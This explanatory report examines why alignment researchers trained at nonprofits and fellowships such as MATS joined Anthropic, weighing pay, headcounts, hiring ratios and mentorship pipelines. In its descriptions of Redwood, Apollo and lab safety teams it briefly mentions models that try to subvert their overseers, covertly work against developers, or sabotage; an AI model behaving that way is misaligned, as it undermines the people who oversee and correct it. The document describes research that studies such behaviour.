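# Why so many nonprofit-trained alignment researchers joined Anthropic

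## The nonprofits, the fellowships and the labs' safety teams

Alignment research is technical work on making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, and on detecting when they do not. Christiano's *AI alignment* describes the aim as machines that faithfully try to do what people want them to do. Three leading AI companies have teams for this work: Anthropic (which makes Claude), OpenAI (ChatGPT) and Google DeepMind (Gemini). Many alignment researchers first learned the work at independent nonprofits or in short fellowships, and a good number of them later joined Anthropic rather than the other two. Proposed explanations include hiring channels, personal ties, Anthropic's mission and working conditions, and the departures of safety staff from OpenAI.

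### Why much of the field began outside companies

The oldest of the nonprofits is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, which Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded in 2000 under a different name. No company then had an AI system capable enough to show the alignment problem, so companies had little commercial reason to hire anyone to work on it. Universities did not teach the subject. Donors paid for the early work, and much of the money later came from the effective altruism movement, which tries to find and fund the most effective ways to do good.

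MIRI's research was largely mathematical and conceptual. Its staff asked how a very capable agent would reason and why training might give it unintended goals. MIRI influenced the field partly through its people. In *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, an early 2026 episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, MATS fellowship co-director Ryan Kidd said that Evan Hubinger and Buck Shlegeris had no doctorates and developed their ideas during years at MIRI. The host, Nathan Labenz, said MIRI now believes that too little time remains for much research and that governments should go straight to a global treaty.

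Shlegeris now runs Redwood Research, also in Berkeley. It describes its work as technical research, analysis and strategic advising, and is best known for its work on AI control, which means methods for getting useful work out of a model safely even if the model is trying to subvert its overseers. Paul Christiano started the Alignment Research Center (ARC) in 2021, after four years on OpenAI's safety team, and ARC has concentrated on theory. METR began as ARC's evaluations group and became a separate nonprofit in 2023. It measures what AI systems can do without human help, including the length of the tasks a model can finish.

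FAR.AI runs events and field-building programmes and pursues several research agendas, each a sustained line of research with its own problem, methods and theory of how it would reduce risk. Apollo Research, in London, tests whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions.

In this report, a nonprofit-trained researcher is someone who did substantial alignment research at an organisation like these, or in a fellowship, before joining a lab.

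### The fellowships

MATS is the largest fellowship for technical alignment research. It pairs new researchers with experienced mentors, mainly in Berkeley and London. It began as a pilot whose organisers picked about five participants, including Kidd, from an introductory course on AI safety. By early 2026 it had taken 446 fellows. For summer 2026, MATS offered fellows twelve weeks of research with a $15,000 stipend, housing and a $12,000 computing budget. About three quarters of fellows continue into a funded extension of six to twelve months.

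MATS mentors include staff from all three labs and from Redwood, METR and Apollo, so a fellow may spend months working under a possible future employer. MATS does not employ its fellows, who live on grants from a third party and need a job or another funder when the grants end.

The research topics are also close to the labs' own work. Kidd said one cohort was roughly 27% evaluations, 26% interpretability (research that explains a model's behaviour from its internal computations) and 18% oversight and control, with the rest in governance, security and theories of agency. A committee of 20 to 40 senior researchers and heads of organisations rates mentor applicants, and its ratings largely determine this mix.

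The Astra Fellowship is a smaller programme at Constellation, a shared research centre in Berkeley. Redwood's careers page directs people who want a fellowship to Astra or MATS. Kidd named half a dozen others, including Pivotal, ERA, SPAR and ARENA, some of which people use to prepare for MATS. The labs also have their own programmes. The Anthropic Fellows Program pays outside researchers to work under Anthropic mentors for several months, and OpenAI launched a Safety Fellowship for external researchers in April 2026.

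### The safety teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic

A safety team is a group inside a lab that mainly does alignment or related safety research, rather than work to make models more capable. The boundary is blurry, and each lab draws it differently.

OpenAI had a safety team by January 2017, when Christiano joined it. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced the company's best-known safety effort, a new team led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike. The team had four years to work out how to steer AI systems much smarter than people, and OpenAI pledged it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. Its first members came from what OpenAI called its previous alignment team. OpenAI dissolved Superalignment in May 2024, after both leaders left, but continued its alignment research. A researcher who later joined the company's Alignment team wrote in *Announcing: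 OpenAI's Alignment Research Blog* that they had found more safety research than expected, much of it too short or informal for the company's main blog.

Superalignment is easy to confuse with Mission Alignment, which OpenAI created in September 2024 and closed in early 2026. The Next Web's *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (2026) calls Mission Alignment the successor to Superalignment. But Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* describes it as seven people whose job was to promote the company's stated mission, so OpenAI was not closing a second technical team.

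In July 2026, Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, put the safety teams under Mia Glaese, who is now vice president of research and safety and, according to Gizmodo, also head of alignment. Chen argued that safety staff inside research get an earlier say over models and launches. Critics answered that a safety team reporting to a research executive has less power to delay a product. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had shut Preparedness, the team that assessed catastrophic risks, at the end of July. OpenAI denies this. By both accounts, senior staff are each responsible for one area of risk, such as biology or cybersecurity. OpenAI says that they report to Saachi Jain, its head of safety.

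Google DeepMind grew out of DeepMind, a London company that Google bought in 2014, and its staff were publishing technical safety research by 2016. Its main safety group today is the AGI Safety and Alignment Team. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that can match people across most intellectual work.) In August 2024 the team had two halves, AGI Alignment and Frontier Safety. In the discussion under *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind*, a team member estimated that it then had 30 to 50 people, depending on who was counted.

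Frontier Safety, which deals with severe risks from Google's most capable models, has since spread across many Google teams, according to Shah and Farquhar (2026), in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*. The work that remains in the core team includes monitoring the reasoning that models write before they answer, interpretability, evaluations for sabotage, and amplified oversight, which studies how a weaker overseer can give good feedback to a stronger AI system. The team used to favour conceptual approaches and avoid problems that were current priorities for Gemini. Shah and Farquhar now think today's models are probably similar enough to later ones for progress to carry over, so part of the team works with Gemini's developers to get its methods into the product.

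Anthropic is the youngest of the three labs. Former OpenAI employees, including the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, founded it in 2021 with AI safety as its stated purpose. It is a public benefit corporation, a legal form that lets directors weigh a public purpose against profit. Fortune (2024) described its Long-Term Benefit Trust as an independent body that has no financial stake and can dismiss board members who fail to uphold the company's mission.

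Anthropic has done safety research since its founding and now divides the work among several teams. It lists an Alignment team, an Interpretability team, a Frontier Red Team that studies what the most capable models mean for cybersecurity, biosecurity and autonomous systems, and a Societal Impacts team that studies how people use AI. In 2025 Anthropic added a ten-person Safeguards Research Team to make models more resistant to jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training) and to work on monitoring for misuse and misalignment.

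In a job advertisement, Anthropic describes Alignment Science as exploratory experiments on the risks of powerful future systems, often done with the interpretability and fine-tuning teams. Its topics include scalable oversight, which is roughly what DeepMind calls amplified oversight. Anthropic says that the Alignment team's researchers also build methods, environments and datasets for training Claude, and work on the persona the model presents to users.

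Someone leaving a nonprofit to work on oversight or interpretability could do so at Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Subject matter alone therefore doesn't explain why people choose one lab over the other, though the style of work and the freedom to publish might.

### Leaving independent work, and choosing a lab

Alignment researchers who move from independent work to Anthropic make two decisions, whether to join a lab at all and which lab to join. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that 40 of 100 nonprofit researchers move to one of the three labs, and that 20 of the 40 choose Anthropic. If all three labs doubled their pay, the 40 might become 60, but the raises alone would be no reason to expect more than half of them to choose Anthropic.

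Pay explains much of why people leave. Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that the labs pay safety researchers the same rates as other staff. He recalled that new hires were paid about $370,000 a couple of years earlier and guessed that mid-level safety staff now earn over a million dollars, though he said he had no private data. He put pay for research scientists at FAR.AI at roughly $100,000 to $170,000, but thought that figure might be out of date. He believed METR pays upwards of $300,000 for most roles. If these figures are right, researchers give up pay by working at a nonprofit, not by working on safety, and the amount varies a lot between nonprofits.

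US tax filings provide firmer but older evidence on nonprofit pay. Kidd collected the pay that AI safety and effective altruism organisations declared for 2019 to 2023, and found that the most common salary in 2023 was around $178,000. The filings cover senior and highly paid employees and omit many people who earn under $100,000, so ordinary staff probably earned less, though Kidd thought the omission made little difference to the medians. Nonprofits also cannot offer their staff shares.

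Computing power explains less than it first appears to, at least for people at the start of their careers. Most MATS fellows spend far less than their $12,000 compute budget, and Kidd said that basically none of them run short. A lab offers access to unreleased models, training runs and records of how people and automated agents use the models, which a larger cloud budget would not buy. Google DeepMind's team, for instance, builds tests for sabotage from real situations in deployment, which outsiders can seldom do.

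That gap has narrowed a little in recent months. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reported that Anthropic had agreed to give METR staff "employee-like access" to its systems, with exceptions including model architectures, and that OpenAI had run a pilot with researchers from METR and Redwood. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo, METR and two other assessors. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the terms fell short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised. Researchers no longer have to join a lab to study frontier models from the inside, though the arrangements are new and reach few people.

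None of this explains a preference for Anthropic unless the labs also differ from one another in the same respects, which they may. Shares in a fast-growing private company carry different risks and potential returns from shares in Google, and two labs with similar budgets can give their safety teams very different portions. Figures comparing labs with nonprofits cannot show these differences. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) describes leading researchers as choosing among companies with different cultures, missions and technical resources, which are reasonable places to look. The following sections examine this choice among labs.

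Leaving a nonprofit and choosing a lab are not always separate decisions. Some researchers would leave for Anthropic but for no other company, so they make only one decision, and a lab salary tempts them only because they find one lab acceptable. The choice also depends on the labs, since researchers can join only a lab that makes them an offer.

The number of openings matters too. Kidd said in early 2026 that Anthropic's Alignment Science team was tripling every year. Google DeepMind's team had reported growing 39% in 2023 and another 37% by August 2024. These figures cover different periods, and the labs may count their teams differently. Still, a team that triples in a year will take in many more nonprofit-trained researchers than a team of similar size that grows by about 40%, even if candidates have no preference between them.

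## How large Anthropic's share is

Nobody has published figures on how many nonprofit-trained researchers Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each employ. Partial evidence indicates that Anthropic probably employs the most. That evidence doesn't show that Anthropic has more than expected given the size and growth of its safety teams.

### Comparing hires with jobs

Suppose that 60 former fellows work at the three labs and that 36 of them, or 60%, are at Anthropic. Whether that is disproportionate depends on Anthropic's share of the labs' safety research jobs. The disproportion ratio is Anthropic's share of nonprofit-trained hires among the three labs, divided by its share of those jobs. If Anthropic has 60% of the jobs, the ratio is 1.0, and the fellows are distributed in proportion to the jobs. If it has 40%, the ratio is 60 ÷ 40, or 1.5, and its share of the jobs doesn't fully explain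 its share of the fellows.

The counts of hires and jobs have to cover the same kind of work, and not all former fellows do safety research. *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* (2024) reports that three alumni surveyed that year said they worked on AI capabilities. Two were at Anthropic, and they described their work as being on the "Pretraining team" and on "Alignment and pretraining". (Pretraining is the first stage of building a language model, in which it learns from a very large body of text.) If six of Anthropic's 36 hires in the example worked on pretraining, and everyone at the other two labs did safety research, Anthropic would have 30 of 54 safety hires, or 56%. With 40% of the jobs, its ratio would be 1.4 rather than 1.5.

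Anthropic's share also depends on whether researchers are counted by their first lab job or their current employer. Someone who went from a nonprofit to OpenAI and then to Anthropic is an OpenAI hire by the first method and an Anthropic hire by the second. Current employers are much easier to look up, but Anthropic's share then includes people who chose another lab first.

Even an accurate ratio of 1.0 would not prove that researchers are indifferent between the labs. A lab may open more positions because many good candidates want to work there. If popularity allowed Anthropic to grow from 40% of the jobs to 60%, the ratio in the example would fall from 1.5 to 1.0.

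### Applications, offers and acceptances

The number of people a lab hires is the number of applicants, times the fraction who get offers, times the fraction of offers accepted. For example, a hypothetical lab that gets 100 applications, makes offers to 10% of applicants and has 80% of its offers accepted hires 8 people. A second lab that gets 50 applications, also makes offers to 10% and has 60% accepted hires 3. The whole gap comes from researchers' decisions about where to apply and which offers to accept.

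The same 8 and 3 hires could come about differently. If both labs got 100 applications but the less successful one made offers to only 5% of applicants, it would still hire 3 people at a 60% acceptance rate. Much of the gap would then come from how many offers each lab made. Anyone who saw only the hiring totals could not tell these situations apart.

Applications and acceptances imperfectly reflect what researchers want. Applications also depend on which jobs people have heard about and where they are willing to live. Acceptances depend on the alternatives, and a researcher whose only offer is from Anthropic has not chosen it over OpenAI by accepting. Researchers who held offers from two labs at once would be the best evidence, but no public source reports how many there were or what they decided.

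The offer rate mostly depends on the lab's own choices, including how many positions it opens and how much it values nonprofit experience. In-house fellowships make the offer rate harder to separate from the application and acceptance rates. A lab that has watched a fellow work for several months may make an offer without requiring an ordinary application, and by then the fellow probably has a good idea of whether to accept.

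### Surveys and datasets of former fellows

MATS is the obvious place to look for the number of alumni who joined Anthropic, since it has surveyed its alumni at least twice. The 2024 survey covered the first four programmes, which ran from the winter of 2021–22 to the summer of 2023, and 72 alumni (46%) replied. Of those respondents, 49% had jobs or internships in AI alignment or control, and another 29% did alignment research independently.

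The survey put safety staff at the labs in the same category as staff at nonprofits, so these percentages don't show what share worked at Anthropic or at the labs as a whole. The hiring results don't separate the labs from other employers either. About 54% of respondents had applied for a job and got past the first round of interviews, and 64% of those who gave details had accepted an offer. The 64% depends both on how often these applicants received offers and on how often they accepted them. MATS said at the time that it was separately tracing where each alumnus ended up.

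A breakdown by lab would still have left out more than half of the alumni, since 72 replies at a 46% response rate imply that about 85 people did not answer. For example, if 10 respondents had been at Anthropic and 5 at the other two labs, Anthropic's share among respondents would have been two thirds. But if the nonrespondents included 5 more people at Anthropic and 15 more at the other two labs, its true share would have been 15 of 35, or 43%.

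MATS surveyed its alumni again in the third quarter of 2025 and received 123 replies. The published analysis has no named author or publisher, but it is part of a review of how MATS chose its summer 2026 fellows, so someone working for or with MATS probably wrote it. The analysis includes a warning that people who answer such surveys tend to be engaged and successful. Its table of outcomes covers 106 respondents from the fourth programme onwards, in groups of 4 to 20.

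The "frontier lab" column in that table is not a reliable estimate of the share of alumni whom labs employ. In the latest cohort, the figure is 100% of 18 people, while the figure for AI safety organisations is 94% of the same 18. Neither outcome is defined. The summary under the table also gives the share at AI safety organisations as 50% to 80% or more, although every cohort in the table is at 83% or higher. The "frontier lab" column might record something other than a current job, or it might contain an error. It also does not separate Anthropic from the other labs.

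MATS's public totals are broader still. *Apply to MATS Summer 2026* reports that about 80% of alumni work in AI safety or security. In an earlier call for applications, MATS said more than 200 alumni worked at organisations including the three labs, the UK AI Security Institute (a government body), RAND, Redwood, METR and Apollo. Anthropic's share of that total could be large or modest.

A dataset of 647 profiles from nine fellowships doesn't depend on who answers a survey, because its compiler looked people up. MATS accounts for 218 profiles, and several other fellowships train people for policy work. The compiler made a quick estimate that about 30 fellows, or 4.5%, worked at frontier AI companies outside the safety teams. No public breakdown by company exists for those 30 or for the fellows who joined safety teams, but the compiler offers the raw data on request to people in the field,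 who could produce one.

A complete tally would give the exact numerator, but the numbers would be small enough for chance to affect the ratio. If 36 of 60 alumni were at Anthropic and each had chosen independently, a 95% confidence interval for the underlying share would run from about 48% to 72%. If Anthropic had 40% of the jobs, the disproportion ratio would then be between about 1.2 and 1.8. That would be good evidence of a real disproportion if the 40% figure were correct.

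### Counts of the labs' safety staff

The number of safety jobs at each lab is also uncertain. In *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, McAleese (2025) estimated how many full-time staff do technical safety research at each of about 70 organisations, including 40 at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI. By these estimates, Anthropic has 47% of the three labs' total. McAleese looked at team pages, LinkedIn profiles and published research, and called each final figure "an intuitive guess".

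Readers of the estimate thought some of these numbers were too low. One put Google DeepMind's safety team at more than 40 people, and another was surprised that both it and Anthropic had so few. McAleese had counted only teams that work full time on technical safety or interpretability, and agreed that the figures might be underestimates because both companies had been growing quickly. Correcting the figures could change Anthropic's share considerably. Raising Google DeepMind's to 50, the top of the range one of its team members gave in 2024, lowers the share to 38%. Doubling only Anthropic's figure raises the share to 64%.

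A newer count uses a much wider definition of safety work. After the labs declined to tell the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson how many safety staff they had, she turned to Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm in London. Glass.ai searched LinkedIn, company websites and news articles and found 373 safety staff at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, according to Mint's reprint of her column, *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?* (2026). Anthropic had 119 of them, or 32%. The column gives no separate figures for the other companies.

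Glass.ai counted people who work on security and on protecting users' mental health, as well as bug bounty participants (outsiders who earn rewards for finding flaws) and safety fellows on temporary contracts. Many of these people do not hold alignment research jobs. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all said that the estimates were too low, but none gave a better number. Anthropic also argued that all its main teams do safety work, so any headcount depends on which jobs are counted as safety jobs.

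The 373 staff include xAI's, so Anthropic's share of the remaining three labs' total must be somewhat above 32%. If 50 of the 373 worked at xAI, Anthropic's share would be 37%. The table shows the disproportion ratio for several possible shares of nonprofit-trained hires, but no one has measured the actual share.

| Anthropic's share of nonprofit-trained hires (hypothetical) | Ratio with McAleese's figures (47% of jobs) | Ratio with Glass.ai's figures (32% of jobs) |
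|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.85 | 1.25 |
| 50% | 1.06 | 1.57 |
| 60% | 1.28 | 1.88 |
| 70% | 1.49 | 2.19 |

If Anthropic had 40% of the hires, one set of headcounts would suggest that nonprofit-trained researchers are underrepresented there, and the other that they are overrepresented. At 60%, both sets would suggest overrepresentation, but it could be modest or nearly twofold. McAleese's narrower definition is closer to alignment research, while Glass.ai's count is more recent and involved less guesswork about team sizes. Neither set is reliable enough to use alone.

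Growth makes the denominator even harder to determine, because hires happen over time and a headcount describes one moment. For example, McAleese's figures give Anthropic 40 staff and Google DeepMind 30. Assume that Anthropic's staff triples in a year, the rate Kidd reported for its Alignment Science team, that Google DeepMind's grows by 37%, the last rate its team reported, and that OpenAI adds five people, which is an invented number. Anthropic would then fill 80 of 96 new positions, or 83%, after starting the year with 47% of the jobs.

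If nonprofit-trained researchers spread evenly over that year's new positions, 83% of them would go to Anthropic. That is about 1.8 times the 47% from the start of the year, even with no preference for Anthropic. A fair comparison would therefore set each year's hires against the positions the labs filled that year. Kidd's rate covers one team and may not hold for all of Anthropic's safety work, so the size of this effect is unknown. But the effect could explain much of what people in the field have noticed.

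### Estimates from people in the field

The most direct evidence that Anthropic's share is large comes from estimates by people who know the field well. One person estimated, in an online argument about Anthropic's influence, that about 55% of the "talent-weighted" safety people in effective altruism work there. They had counted names in spreadsheets over several years and checked the result with others, but have not published the spreadsheets.

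"Talent-weighted" means that people whom the estimator considers more able count for more. If 40 of 100 people work at Anthropic and each of them counts twice as much as each of the other 60, Anthropic's weighted share is 80 of 140, or 57%, rather than 40%. The estimator said that Anthropic's share was also well above 50% in an unweighted list of full-time staff, but thought that this list overcounted Anthropic.

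Anthropic's share is much lower in McAleese's figures, where its 40 people are about 7% of the roughly 600 who then did technical safety research anywhere. Part of the difference arises because McAleese included university laboratories and government institutes whose staff may have nothing to do with effective altruism. Anthropic has also grown since then, and McAleese probably undercounted its researchers. Adjusting for all three would raise Anthropic's share, but without the spreadsheets it is impossible to say whether it would reach 55%.

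If the 55% were right, Anthropic's share among the three labs alone would be at least that high, since excluding people who work elsewhere can only raise it. Dividing 55% by Anthropic's share in each of the two sets of headcounts gives a ratio of about 1.2 or 1.7. This is suggestive, but it treats people in effective altruism and nonprofit-trained researchers as the same group. Many people are in both, but a researcher can take part in the movement without having worked at a nonprofit. The weighting is also a matter of opinion.

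More concrete evidence comes from a public discussion in which someone who has worked in the field for years listed, from memory, 30 experienced safety researchers at Anthropic. Going by the list's descriptions of their backgrounds, 21 had spent several years on safety work at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and 9 had worked full time on safety in academia or at nonprofits. Its compiler expected about two mistakes and a similar number of uncertain or borderline cases.

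More than two thirds of the people on this list had come to Anthropic from safety work at a competitor, so its large number of experienced safety researchers is not a reliable measure of how many it recruited from nonprofits. The list cannot give a share of hires, because it covers only Anthropic and leaves out junior staff. People who came from another lab may also have worked at a nonprofit before that.

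Others in the same discussion disagreed about whether METR had drawn too many people away from other work, but agreed that Anthropic had drawn far more. One thought that Anthropic had greatly reduced the supply of technical safety researchers elsewhere, and Google DeepMind only moderately. These are impressions from people who hire in the same small market and know many of the researchers by name. They support the claim that Anthropic has attracted many researchers, but they do not account for how many jobs each lab had to fill.

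### Engineers moving between labs

The best-known figures on Anthropic's hiring are for engineers, not nonprofit-trained alignment researchers. SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm that tracks careers through public profiles, reported that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than to move the other way. For DeepMind, the ratio was nearly 11 to 1. SignalFire thought some of this was to be expected, because Anthropic was a fashionable new company and DeepMind had a larger staff with many long-serving employees.

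SignalFire did not report how many moves lay behind either ratio, or whether it had adjusted for the size of the companies. Suppose 80 engineers leave a company of 2,000 for a company of 500, and 10 go the other way. Eight times as many people moved to the smaller company as left it for the larger one. But the larger company lost 4% of its engineers and the smaller one lost 2%, so an engineer at the larger company was only twice as likely to switch. The phrase "eight times more likely" could refer to the ratio of the number of moves or the ratio of the rates.

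These ratios are weak evidence about nonprofit-trained researchers, even if they are exact. They leave out researchers who go straight from Redwood or MATS to Anthropic, because those people did not come from OpenAI or DeepMind. Someone who trained at a nonprofit and joined OpenAI before moving to Anthropic is counted, but not separately from other engineers. Safety staff are also a small part of the labs' workforce. Glass.ai's 373 people were about 3% of the more than 11,000 employees at the four companies it studied, so safety researchers could have moved in quite a different pattern without changing the totals much.

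The ratio for DeepMind could understate how many people wanted to move to Anthropic. *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic* (Nolan, 2025) mentions reports that DeepMind was holding some researchers to non-compete clauses of six to twelve months, which would delay moves and might discourage a few altogether.

SignalFire also found that 80% of Anthropic's employees were still there at the end of their second year, compared with 78% at DeepMind and 67% at OpenAI. The two-point gap between Anthropic and DeepMind is much smaller than the 11-to-1 ratio of moves between them would suggest. DeepMind was keeping most of its recent hires, and the ratio describes where people went once they had decided to leave.

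The firm has since put Anthropic's offer acceptance rate, one of the three factors that determine hiring, at 95%. But that rate covers the whole company, and a comparison would need the rates for safety researchers at all three labs. SignalFire (2026), the next edition of the talent report, examines how the labs organise their staff and does not update the ratios between the labs.

More recent figures come from Zeki Data, a British company that tracked 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering roles at ten companies. Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, reported that 25% of those who had left DeepMind in the previous twelve months went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. Zeki also found that Anthropic had 22 arrivals for every departure in 2025, compared with 5.7 at OpenAI. DeepMind's ratio was about 2 by the third quarter of 2026. Zeki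 relied on public information and did not separate safety researchers from other staff.

Zeki's data show how much the conclusion depends on the number of openings at each company, even when the data on who moved where are fairly good. Among people who left DeepMind for either Anthropic or OpenAI, 64% chose Anthropic. Zeki put annual growth in research and engineering staff since 2022 at 152% for Anthropic and 97% for OpenAI. If the two companies had started a year with equally large research staffs and grown at those rates, Anthropic would have added 61% of the new positions, close to the 64% of DeepMind leavers it attracted. If OpenAI had started with twice as many staff, Anthropic would have added only 44% of the positions, and its share of the leavers would be about one and a half times its share of the positions.

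## How mentorship and fellowships lead to jobs

A fellowship lets a lab hire people whose work its researchers already know. A lab researcher mentors a fellow for several months, and they write a paper together. By then the mentor has a good idea of how the fellow works, and can give them a reference or help them get an offer. A fellow who accepts may later mentor others, some of whom may also join the lab.

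This loop could favour the lab with the most mentors, even if fellows start with no preference. It may help explain why more nonprofit-trained researchers work at Anthropic than at OpenAI, which seems to have supplied few MATS mentors before 2025. It is a weaker explanation for a gap between Anthropic and Google DeepMind, because DeepMind's staff have also mentored many MATS fellows.

### What a mentor learns about a fellow

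Mentors learn about fellows' abilities before the fellowship begins. Filan and Kidd's *MATS mentor selection* describes a "chain of trust" in which advisers help choose mentors, who then choose fellows. In the winter of 2023–24, MATS accepted 15% of 429 applicants, but acceptance rates for individual mentors ranged from 2.6% to 33%. Most mentors set demanding questions or tasks. Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, first took 30 people into a training phase of about a month, then picked 10 of them for the main programme, based mostly on their performance in a two-week research sprint.

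Fellows meet their mentors at least once a week. The median fellow that winter reported two hours of contact a week, or about 20 hours over ten weeks. MATS also has research managers, who help fellows plan their projects and deal with obstacles. MATS first tried this role with Ethan Perez, who leads a safety research team at Anthropic. The manager met each of Perez's fellows every week and sent Perez a report on their progress and problems. An employer would learn much less about a candidate from a job interview. A fellow who goes on to the extension may work with the same mentor for most of a year.

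A mentor's knowledge of a fellow is especially useful when the fellow has few formal credentials. *MATS Summer 2023 Retrospective* (Rocket, Gil and colleagues, 2023) reported that only 13% of that summer's 60 fellows had a PhD. A lab that employs a fellow's mentor can ask the mentor what the fellow is like to work with. Other labs have to rely more on papers, tests, interviews and outside references.

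Mentors also judge whether fellows are ready for a job. In its review of the winter 2023–24 programme, MATS reported that mentors thought 41% of the fellows they evaluated could get an offer from an AI safety team within a year. The mentors were forecasting offers from safety teams in general, so we can't infer how many fellows they wanted for their own teams.

Fellows also learn about the lab. They see how their mentor makes decisions, meet some of the mentor's colleagues, and find out which projects the team cares about. A fellow with two similar job offers might prefer the team they know, though someone who had a bad experience there might choose the other.

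### Evan Hubinger and the people he mentored

In the summer of 2022, Evan Hubinger was a research fellow at MIRI and mentored Johannes Treutlein through MATS. They wrote a paper together, and Treutlein then started a PhD at the University of California, Berkeley. Hubinger moved to Anthropic, where he set up a team to look for ways the company's alignment methods could fail. Treutlein has worked at Anthropic on the same subject since 2024. In MATS's *Launch your career in AI alignment & security*, he credits the programme with acting as "a matchmaker" between him and Hubinger.

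Nina Panickssery joined Anthropic as a research scientist after a MATS fellowship in the summer of 2023. Her mentor was Hubinger, who had already moved to Anthropic. Her research at MATS led to a paper on steering a language model by changing its internal computations, and the paper won an award at a major conference in 2024. When MATS advertised its winter 2024–25 programme, little more than a year after her fellowship, it listed both her and Hubinger as Anthropic mentors.

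Dan Valentine, one of Perez's former fellows, now works at Anthropic too. MATS's *Summer 2023* lists a paper on debate between AI models that he wrote as a fellow with others, including Perez and Samuel Bowman, who leads another research group at Anthropic. Valentine recalled that Perez had helped the fellows get access to more models and computing power and introduced them to people who became collaborators.

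These histories show that some fellows joined their mentors' employer, but not why. Hubinger may have recommended Panickssery, or she may have got the job without his help. A published paper would also have made her a stronger candidate at other labs.

Other fellows whom Hubinger mentored went on to run research organisations instead of joining Anthropic. Marius Hobbhahn became chief executive of Apollo Research, and Jesse Hoogland runs Timaeus. Hobbhahn has said that Apollo almost certainly would not exist without MATS, because Apollo's founders got to know and trust one another there.

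Of the 13 former fellows MATS features on its home page, three work at Anthropic and none work at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. MATS chose these fellows to promote the programme, so they are not a representative sample.

### How many mentors came from each lab

In the winter of 2023–24, about a third of MATS fellows probably had a mentor at a lab. MATS never published that figure, but we can estimate it from mentors' ratings of how committed fellows were to reducing risks from AI. About 85% of fellows scored at least 6 out of 10, and 27% of this group had a lab mentor, compared with 63% of the remaining fellows. The overall share was therefore about 0.85 × 27% + 0.15 × 63%, or 32%.

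If that share holds for all 63 fellows, about 20 had lab mentors. Nanda said he had 10 fellows that winter, so he mentored about half of them. Google DeepMind therefore probably supplied at least as many places as Anthropic and OpenAI combined. By summer 2026, Nanda had worked with about 60 MATS fellows, according to MATS's *Summer 2026*. If a mentor's lab alone determined where fellows went, many of them should have joined Google DeepMind. Joseph Bloom, one of Nanda's fellows that winter, went to the UK AI Security Institute, but there is no public record of where most of the others went.

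For the winter of 2024–25, MATS named 34 mentors and gave employers for nearly all of them. Seven worked at Anthropic, six at Google DeepMind and none at OpenAI. A reader later counted 55 mentors on the MATS website, so the list was incomplete. Mentors also take different numbers of fellows, so the seven from Anthropic may have offered fewer places than the six from DeepMind. Still, the call for applicants also named Anthropic and Google DeepMind among mentors' employers but not OpenAI. MATS added OpenAI in the call for summer 2025.

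The lists for 2026 are harder to compare because MATS now groups many mentors into shared streams, each with its own application. The summer 2026 programme had 100 mentors and 120 fellows. The *Anthropic and OpenAI Megastream* lists 13 mentors, all of whom work at Anthropic. Anthropic also ran the session at which researchers from Anthropic, Redwood, OpenAI and other organisations proposed projects to the fellows. Whoever proposed a project became its main mentor, so some OpenAI staff may have mentored fellows without appearing on the list.

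MATS's *Anthropic* describes an autumn 2026 stream with 11 mentors from the company. The stream is in the San Francisco Bay Area, where most MATS fellows work, while MATS's *Google DeepMind* places DeepMind's stream in London. This may give Anthropic an advantage with fellows who want to stay in California, whatever they think of DeepMind's research.

Anthropic's 13 mentors are a sizeable group but far from a majority of the 100, and other Anthropic staff may be elsewhere in the programme. Four of the 13 had previously worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or both. One of them, Scott Emmons, was on the winter 2024–25 list as a DeepMind mentor. When mentors like Emmons change jobs, fellows who want to keep working with them have a reason to consider the new employer. Anthropic's large number of mentors is therefore partly a result of its success in hiring, and possibly also a cause of it.

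A lab's small lead in mentors could grow over time. Suppose a lab has seven mentors with three fellows each and hires a fifth of those 21 fellows, about four people. If two of them become mentors, the lab will have nine mentors for the next round. A lab that starts with no mentors gains none this way. But MATS limits this effect by deciding how many fellows each mentor can take, based partly on ratings from outside advisers. In the winter of 2024–25, 87 people applied to be mentors and asked for 223 fellows in total, while MATS expected to take 80.

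### The Anthropic Fellows Program and its rivals

Anthropic runs its own fellowship, where it doesn't have to share places with other employers. It reports that more than 200 people have taken part since early 2025. Fellows spend four months on research that fits the company's priorities, and receive a stipend and about $15,000 a month for computing. Mentors propose projects, and fellows choose among them and help to shape the work. More than 65% of fellows have published research from the programme.

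Applicants to Anthropic's fellowship do not need a PhD, published papers or machine learning experience. Anthropic says it cares much more about whether they can do research. Past fellows have come from physics, mathematics and cybersecurity as well as computer science. The programme can therefore bring in people who would struggle to get an ordinary research job, and give Anthropic four months to see how good they are.

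Anthropic initially reported that over 40% of its first cohort of fellows had joined the company full time. It now reports over 35% across past cohorts. The decline may be small, since the actual figures could be 41% and 39%. Later cohorts might have included fewer people Anthropic wanted to hire, or some recent fellows might not have had time to receive an offer and start work.

Even at the lower rate, at least 53 fellows joined Anthropic if the cohorts in the calculation included 150 of the 200 fellows, and at least 70 did if they included all 200. Both figures exceed McAleese's 2025 estimate that Anthropic had 40 technical safety staff, so even if that estimate was low, the fellowship could account for a substantial part of the growth in Anthropic's safety teams since then.

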